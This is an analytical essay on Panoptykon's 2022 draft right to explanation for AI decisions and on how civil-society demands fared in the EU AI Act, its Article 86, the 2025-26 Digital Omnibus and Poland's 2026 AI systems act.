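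Comparison with other people is the hardest of the six elements to apply. Every applicant in a ranking may have a different outcome, so an employer would have to decide whether "outcome" means the rank, the score or the rejection, and then who counts as similar. An applicant with the same employment gap might have ten more years of experience, and the draft has no test for whether the two are comparable. The drafters protected other people's personal data, but in a small pool even an anonymous comparison could reveal who the other candidate was.

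There is still a good reason to ask for it, because an individual explanation can be accurate and still conceal discrimination. A gap in employment may look like a neutral reason for rejecting a woman even if the software didn't count the same gap against men. It might be fairer to give the applicant the reasons for her own result and let a supervisory authority compare applicants, since the authority could inspect everyone's data without passing it on, though she would then have to depend on it to investigate.

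The draft has no equivalent protection for trade secrets. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* lists companies' proprietary rights among the standard arguments against such a right, though it favours the right overall. In Poland, Czapska, Fiałka and colleagues (2023) opened a volume for the data-protection authority with a chapter on the boundary between transparency and business secrecy.

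The seriousness of this objection depends on what the deployer has to reveal. None of the six elements requires source code or the exact weight of each factor, and an applicant who learns that her employment gap counted against her could hardly use that to rebuild the software. A competitor or a CV-writing service that collected hundreds of explanations might learn much more, and could coach applicants to satisfy the system. The draft would have been stronger with a rule for such conflicts, such as one letting a company show the disputed details to an authority in confidence. Without one, companies would probably have invoked trade secrecy anyway and left the courts to settle the disputes.

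The draft also puts the duty to explain on the deployer, which may not have the answer. An employer that rents ranking software sees a list of names and scores. The Commission's proposal obliged providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions and information about how the system works, but general information doesn't explain one applicant's rank. Panoptykon's amendment does not require providers to build systems that can produce individual explanations. For profiling and recommendation systems outside the high-risk category, the deployer was not guaranteed even the general information.

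Some systems may be unable to produce such reasons at all. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) reports scholars' doubts about whether a right to explanation can work in practice, because complex models are hard to translate into terms that people understand. A plausible summary generated afterwards may misstate what the model did. Taken seriously, the amendment would therefore have barred employers from rejecting people with the help of software that could not give reliable reasons. Panoptykon might well have welcomed that result, but the drafters did not state it explicitly.

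The recruiter's part is also hard to establish. A recruiter may sincerely report ignoring a ranking that in fact affected how they read everything else, and an employer facing a complaint has reason to play down whichever influence looks worse. The applicant could not check the answer to (e), though she could compare it with the rest of the explanation.

The duty would also have been very broad. It would have covered search engines and recommendation systems as well as recruitment and welfare, and people who see a notice on every website soon stop reading them. The draft also includes registration rules, building on AlgorithmWatch's paper, under which deployers would enter each use of these systems in the EU database. Public authorities would have to register every AI system they used, a request from the open letter of April 2021 that the joint statement had dropped. Registration is a small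 burden for a welfare office given the public scrutiny it allows, but it is harder to justify for a small online shop with a "recommended for you" panel. The drafters neither exempted small businesses nor estimated what compliance would cost them.

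## What became of the demands, 2022 to 2026

On 20 April 2022, shortly before the coalition published its issue papers, the European Parliament's two lead committees released a draft report with their first changes to the AI Act. Nine organisations responded on 4 May, and the European Disability Forum's *Civil society and EDF reacts to European Parliament's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists Panoptykon among them.

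The coalition gave the committees' draft a mixed verdict in AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report*. Under the draft, affected people could complain to a national authority, and deployers of high-risk systems would have to tell people when a system was helping to make decisions about them. Public authorities would have to register their use of such systems. But the draft included neither a fundamental rights impact assessment nor a right to an explanation. The coalition, like Panoptykon in its paper, doubted that the GDPR would provide that right.

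In Poland, Panoptykon commissioned a report from Polityka Insight, a Warsaw policy-analysis company, to encourage debate before the votes in Parliament. Polityka Insight stated that Panoptykon had no influence over the conclusions. *Sztuczna inteligencja pod kontrolą* ("Artificial intelligence under control"; Łuczyn 2022) presented EDRi's demands alongside those of business associations. The Czech government, which was then chairing the Council, had proposed that a system would be high-risk only if it made decisions without human oversight. Łuczyn pointed out that a company could then lower the official risk by having an employee formally approve the results. The word "solely" had created the same problem in the GDPR.

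On 17 October 2022, civil-society organisations wrote to the Czech deputy prime minister and other ministers that the Council's text lacked essential protections (Amnesty International, *Ensure fundamental rights protections in the Council position on the AI Act*, 2022). The position the Council agreed at the end of the year still had an extra test for high-risk systems and exempted national security from the Act altogether.

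Panoptykon was one of fourteen drafters of the appeal that EDRi and its partners sent to members of Parliament in April 2023. It was also one of thirteen drafters of the coalition's July 2023 statement, Amnesty International's *EU Trilogues*, which lists 150 signatories. In it, the coalition discussed the extra test at length, arguing that developers would decide for themselves whether their systems posed a "significant" risk and that large companies would have a reason to understate it. The coalition campaigned on the same point that autumn.

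### Szymielewicz and Konopczyński in 2023

Szymielewicz discussed the law in a 2023 interview with the European AI & Society Fund. She expected police to use AI to transcribe speech, analyse CCTV footage and merge previously incompatible databases. Because abuse inside such systems would be very hard to detect, she wanted strict rules on transparency and oversight for AI in policing and justice "before they become the new normal".

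The European Court of Human Rights had just ruled against Russia for using facial recognition to identify and arrest a protester in Moscow. Szymielewicz warned that if the AI Act set no limits, activists in the EU might have to bring similar cases. She spoke of legal boundaries and independent oversight but did not repeat the coalition's demand for a complete ban on remote biometric identification. This is weak evidence of disagreement, because Panoptykon had helped draft the July statement, which demanded the ban.

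In the same interview she said that civil society could not match industry's resources, that organisations "need to speak with one voice to get heard", and that funders should help them set common objectives. She was discussing large online platforms and the Digital Services Act. The AI Act coalition worked in much the same way, but her remarks do not show what she did in it.

Panoptykon's Filip Konopczyński wrote about the draft in more detail that August, in Verfassungsblog's *One Act to Rule Them All* (2023). He thought Parliament had considerably improved the Commission's text but that the right to an explanation was still too narrow. Even the most generous version covered only high-risk systems, which would leave consumers with little protection as AI became an ordinary part of products and services. He also doubted that people could complain effectively about public bodies, and he objected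 to companies assessing their own systems. He wanted a total ban on biometric identification, because even minor exceptions could lead governments to buy the technology "just in case". The article appeared under his name, but its complaint about explanations matches Panoptykon's 2022 paper, which had also covered profiling and recommendation systems.

### Article 86 and the six elements

Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023, and Parliament and the Council adopted the Act in 2024. Article 86 contains a right to explanation. It applies when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to European Commission's *Article 86*, the deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations"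 of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Set against the six elements in Panoptykon's draft, the result is:

| Panoptykon's draft, 2022 | Article 86 |
|---|---|
| (a) Reasoning behind the system's outcome in this case | Partly: the main elements of the decision, but not expressly the reasons for the system's output |
| (b) Data that had a significant impact | Not mentioned |
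| (c) Category or group in which the system placed the person | Not mentioned |
| (d) Comparison with people in similar circumstances | Not mentioned |
| (e) Human involvement and the system's influence | Largely: the system's role in the decision-making procedure |
| (f) Rights to a remedy | Not mentioned |

Without (b) and (c), the elements easiest to check, an employer could tell a rejected applicant that the recruiter wanted more experience and consulted a ranking, without saying why the software ranked her so low. Parliament's June 2023 version also required an explanation of the related input data, but the negotiators dropped that requirement.

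Courts could still interpret the article to include some of this. According to *Recital 171*, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but create no duties of their own. BEUC combines this aim with the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a woman who had failed an automated credit check for a phone contract. The company refused to explain the result, partly citing trade secrecy, but the Court held that it had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied. BEUC concludes that an explanation under Article 86 must include the specific data used and how the deployer reached the outcome. That would restore (b) and most of (a), and perhaps (c). However, the Court was interpreting the GDPR in that case and has yet to rule on Article 86.

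The right is also narrower than Panoptykon wanted. It covers the Act's list of sensitive uses, except critical infrastructure, and leaves out personalised prices, targeted advertising and recommendation systems unless they fall within that list. National or EU law can restrict it further, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

The article does not say "solely", so a deployer cannot avoid the obligation just by showing that a human took the final decision. But the recital describes decisions based "mainly" on a system's output, and BEUC summarises the right in the same way. If courts read it that way, the employer could argue that the ranking was only one factor among many, and the applicant would again have to prove something that only the employer knows.

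Practical guidance has begun to appear on the right to an explanation under Article 86. Austria's social affairs ministry has published a consumer manual that explains when the right applies and what people can ask for, and includes a model letter (Sozialministerium 2025). BEUC wants EU guidelines that would also require deployers who refuse to explain a decision to give reasons within a short deadline. No court is known to have applied Article 86.

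### Notice, complaints and impact assessments

Notice fared best of the demands in Panoptykon's paper. Article 26 requires deployers of listed high-risk systems to inform people when a system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. The binding text does not specify what else the notice must contain, but under a recital it should also include the system's purpose and mention the right to an explanation. The requirement does not cover the large group of profiling and recommendation systems in Panoptykon's draft.

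The coalition compared the final text with its demands in Amnesty International's *EU’s AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (April 2024). It acknowledged the new right to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises products on sale, but doubted that these authorities could enforce the rules. It also objected that people had no right to be represented and that public-interest organisations could not lodge complaints.

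The last objection seems too strong. Under Article 85, "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect a breach can complain, which on its face includes an organisation like Panoptykon. The Act also brought AI within the EU's directive on collective consumer actions, as BEUC had urged in 2022, though such actions are of little use to job applicants, who are not usually acting as consumers. The coalition did not get the complaints procedure in its 2022 amendments, which would have required an authority to report the outcome within three months.

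The coalition wanted every deployer of a high-risk AI system to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The Act requires one only from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A private employer that ranks job applicants with software usually does not have to carry one out.

The coalition's main criticism was that deployers must list the risks and plan what to do if they materialise, but have no explicit duty to judge whether the risks are acceptable or to prevent them. EDRi's 2022 paper proposed barring deployers from using systems whose risks they could not adequately reduce. Late in the talks, negotiators also removed a requirement to involve outside groups.

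Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems in the EU database, with a summary of the assessment, but private deployers do not have to. Police and migration authorities register less information, in a section closed to the public, so the public can see least in the areas where Szymielewicz had asked for strict oversight.

### The prohibitions and the high-risk test

The final list of bans is longer than the Commission's but omits much of what the joint statement demanded. The ban on social scoring now also covers companies, as the coalition had asked. Emotion recognition is banned at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, but police and border authorities may still use it. The ban on predicting crime covers only assessments of individuals based "solely" on profiling or personality traits, and the word "solely" had already weakened the GDPR. The ban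 does not cover predicting crime by neighbourhood.

Police may still use live facial recognition for purposes such as finding certain victims and suspects or preventing terrorist attacks. The Act regulates searches of recorded footage but does not ban them. The coalition feared that the EU had made such surveillance legitimate by setting out when it is allowed. Whether it did depends on what national law permitted before, since the Act's exceptions do not authorise police to use live identification unless their country passes its own rules.

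The coalition also lost the argument about classification and blamed heavy industry lobbying. A provider may decide that its system poses no significant risk even if it is on the high-risk list, but must then register that conclusion. However, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. This matters for the cases in Panoptykon's paper, because software that scores applicants on their likely performance would normally remain subject to the high-risk rules.

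### Who can claim credit

Konopczyński wrote that the impact assessment and the new procedural rights in Parliament's text would have been impossible without campaigns that NGOs coordinated within the EDRi network. ECNL's *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) credits the assessment to two years of advocacy by ECNL and its coalition partners. In April 2024 the coalition wrote that it had "successfully convinced" the EU institutions of the need for an impact assessment. BEUC claims to have successfully called for Article 86.

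The order of events gives these claims some support. Neither the Commission's proposal nor the committees' draft of April 2022 provided for an impact assessment or a right to an explanation. The coalition asked for both and published proposed wording, and Parliament adopted versions of both in June 2023. But others were asking too, and the coalition's May 2022 statement cites a Dutch parliamentary motion for mandatory human rights assessments of algorithms. All the organisations claiming success also had an incentive to impress their members or funders.

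The coalition's influence on the trilogue is harder to judge. ECNL describes more than 36 hours of closed negotiations, including a first session of 22 hours, in which the Council presidency pressed Parliament's sleep-deprived negotiators to give way on policing and national security. Outsiders can compare each side's opening position with the final text, but this does not show whether a negotiator defended the impact assessment because of the coalition's arguments, or whether governments accepted it because it had become weak enough to be harmless.

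There is even less evidence of Panoptykon's own influence. The distinctive elements of its paper, such as the comparison with similar people, do not appear in the Act, where they would have suggested that legislators had used its wording. According to AlgoSoc, the right to explanation entered the Act "relatively quietly", with little discussion of its implications. Comparing Panoptykon's draft with the more than 3,000 amendments tabled by members of Parliament would be a better test of its influence than anyone's later account. In its April 2024 assessment, the coalition named eleven contributors, none of them from Panoptykon, though it also thanked all the organisations involved.

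### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would delay and change parts of the Act before most of the high-risk rules had taken effect. One change would delete the duty to register a system that its provider had judged not to be high-risk. Without registration, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing that a company had wrongly exempted itself. Panoptykon signed the European Disability Forum's *A call to EU legislators*, a joint appeal against the deletion.

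On 15 April 2026, EDRi, Panoptykon and 39 other organisations published an open letter asking the EU institutions to reject the Omnibus altogether. They objected that the Commission had proposed far more than technical changes without an impact assessment or adequate public consultation. By then, Parliament and the Council had restored the registration duty in their own positions, but companies would no longer have to state their reasons for the exemption or the countries where they sold the system. The signatories also warned that bodies protecting fundamental rights would lose the power to request documents directly from companies and public institutions. Panoptykon's position is known from these joint texts, but no statement on the Omnibus by Szymielewicz herself is known.

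The Polish government took the opposite view. Dariusz Standerski, deputy minister for digital affairs, argued in Rzeczpospolita's *Wiceminister cyfryzacji* (2026) that businesses could not be expected to comply fully with complicated duties when the Commission had still not issued guidelines. He said Poland was satisfied with the deal, which he described as more a delay than a simplification. His argument is reasonable, but the delay also postpones protection for people whom these systems already affect and who are not responsible for the late guidelines.

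The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it delayed the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education, credit and policing from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It delayed those for AI in regulated products until August 2028. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also gives companies a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, and the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role. MLex's *EU legislative package to simplify AI rules to come into force* (2026) describes a new ban on AI-generated sexual deepfakes made without consent and on child sexual abuse material. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

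The right to an explanation in Article 86 may already apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its original starting date as 2 August 2026, and the Commission's updated text marks no change to the article. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay covers most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On that reading, people can already ask for an explanation, but deployers do not have to tell them about the system until December 2027, although Panoptykon had treated notice and explanation as parts of one remedy. A deployer might also argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply.

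### Poland's AI systems act

Someone in Poland who receives no explanation, or a useless one, can complain to a new authority. Poland's AI systems act, *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (Dziennik Ustaw, 2026), creates a Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence, with a chair, two deputies and four members chosen by the competition and consumer, financial, broadcasting and telecommunications authorities. The data-protection authority cooperates with the commission on some matters but has no vote. In their April 2021 letter, EDRi and Panoptykon wanted data-protection authorities to lead enforcement. But in 2023 Szymielewicz described the Polish one as politicised, under-resourced and ineffective, so even people who shared the coalition's aims might have seen some appeal in leaving it out.

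The act is generous to companies. For 150 złoty, a company can ask the commission how the law applies to its plans. If the commission does not answer within 30 days, or 60 in especially complicated cases, the company's own interpretation counts as the official opinion.

The act does not apply to national security matters involving the secret services. It leaves supervision of their use of AI within the government, under the prime minister or a minister who coordinates the services. In the 2023 interview, Szymielewicz had complained that no independent body supervised Poland's intelligence services.

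Rzeczpospolita's *Od dziś nowe prawo dla AI w Polsce* (2026) reported that most of the act took effect on 11 August 2026, with complaints due to start in October. The first had already arrived by 30 September, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026), an interview with the commission's chair, Pamela Krzypkowska. She argued that people are behind AI's "black boxes" and cannot shift responsibility onto the technology. The commission is not known to have ruled on a refused explanation.
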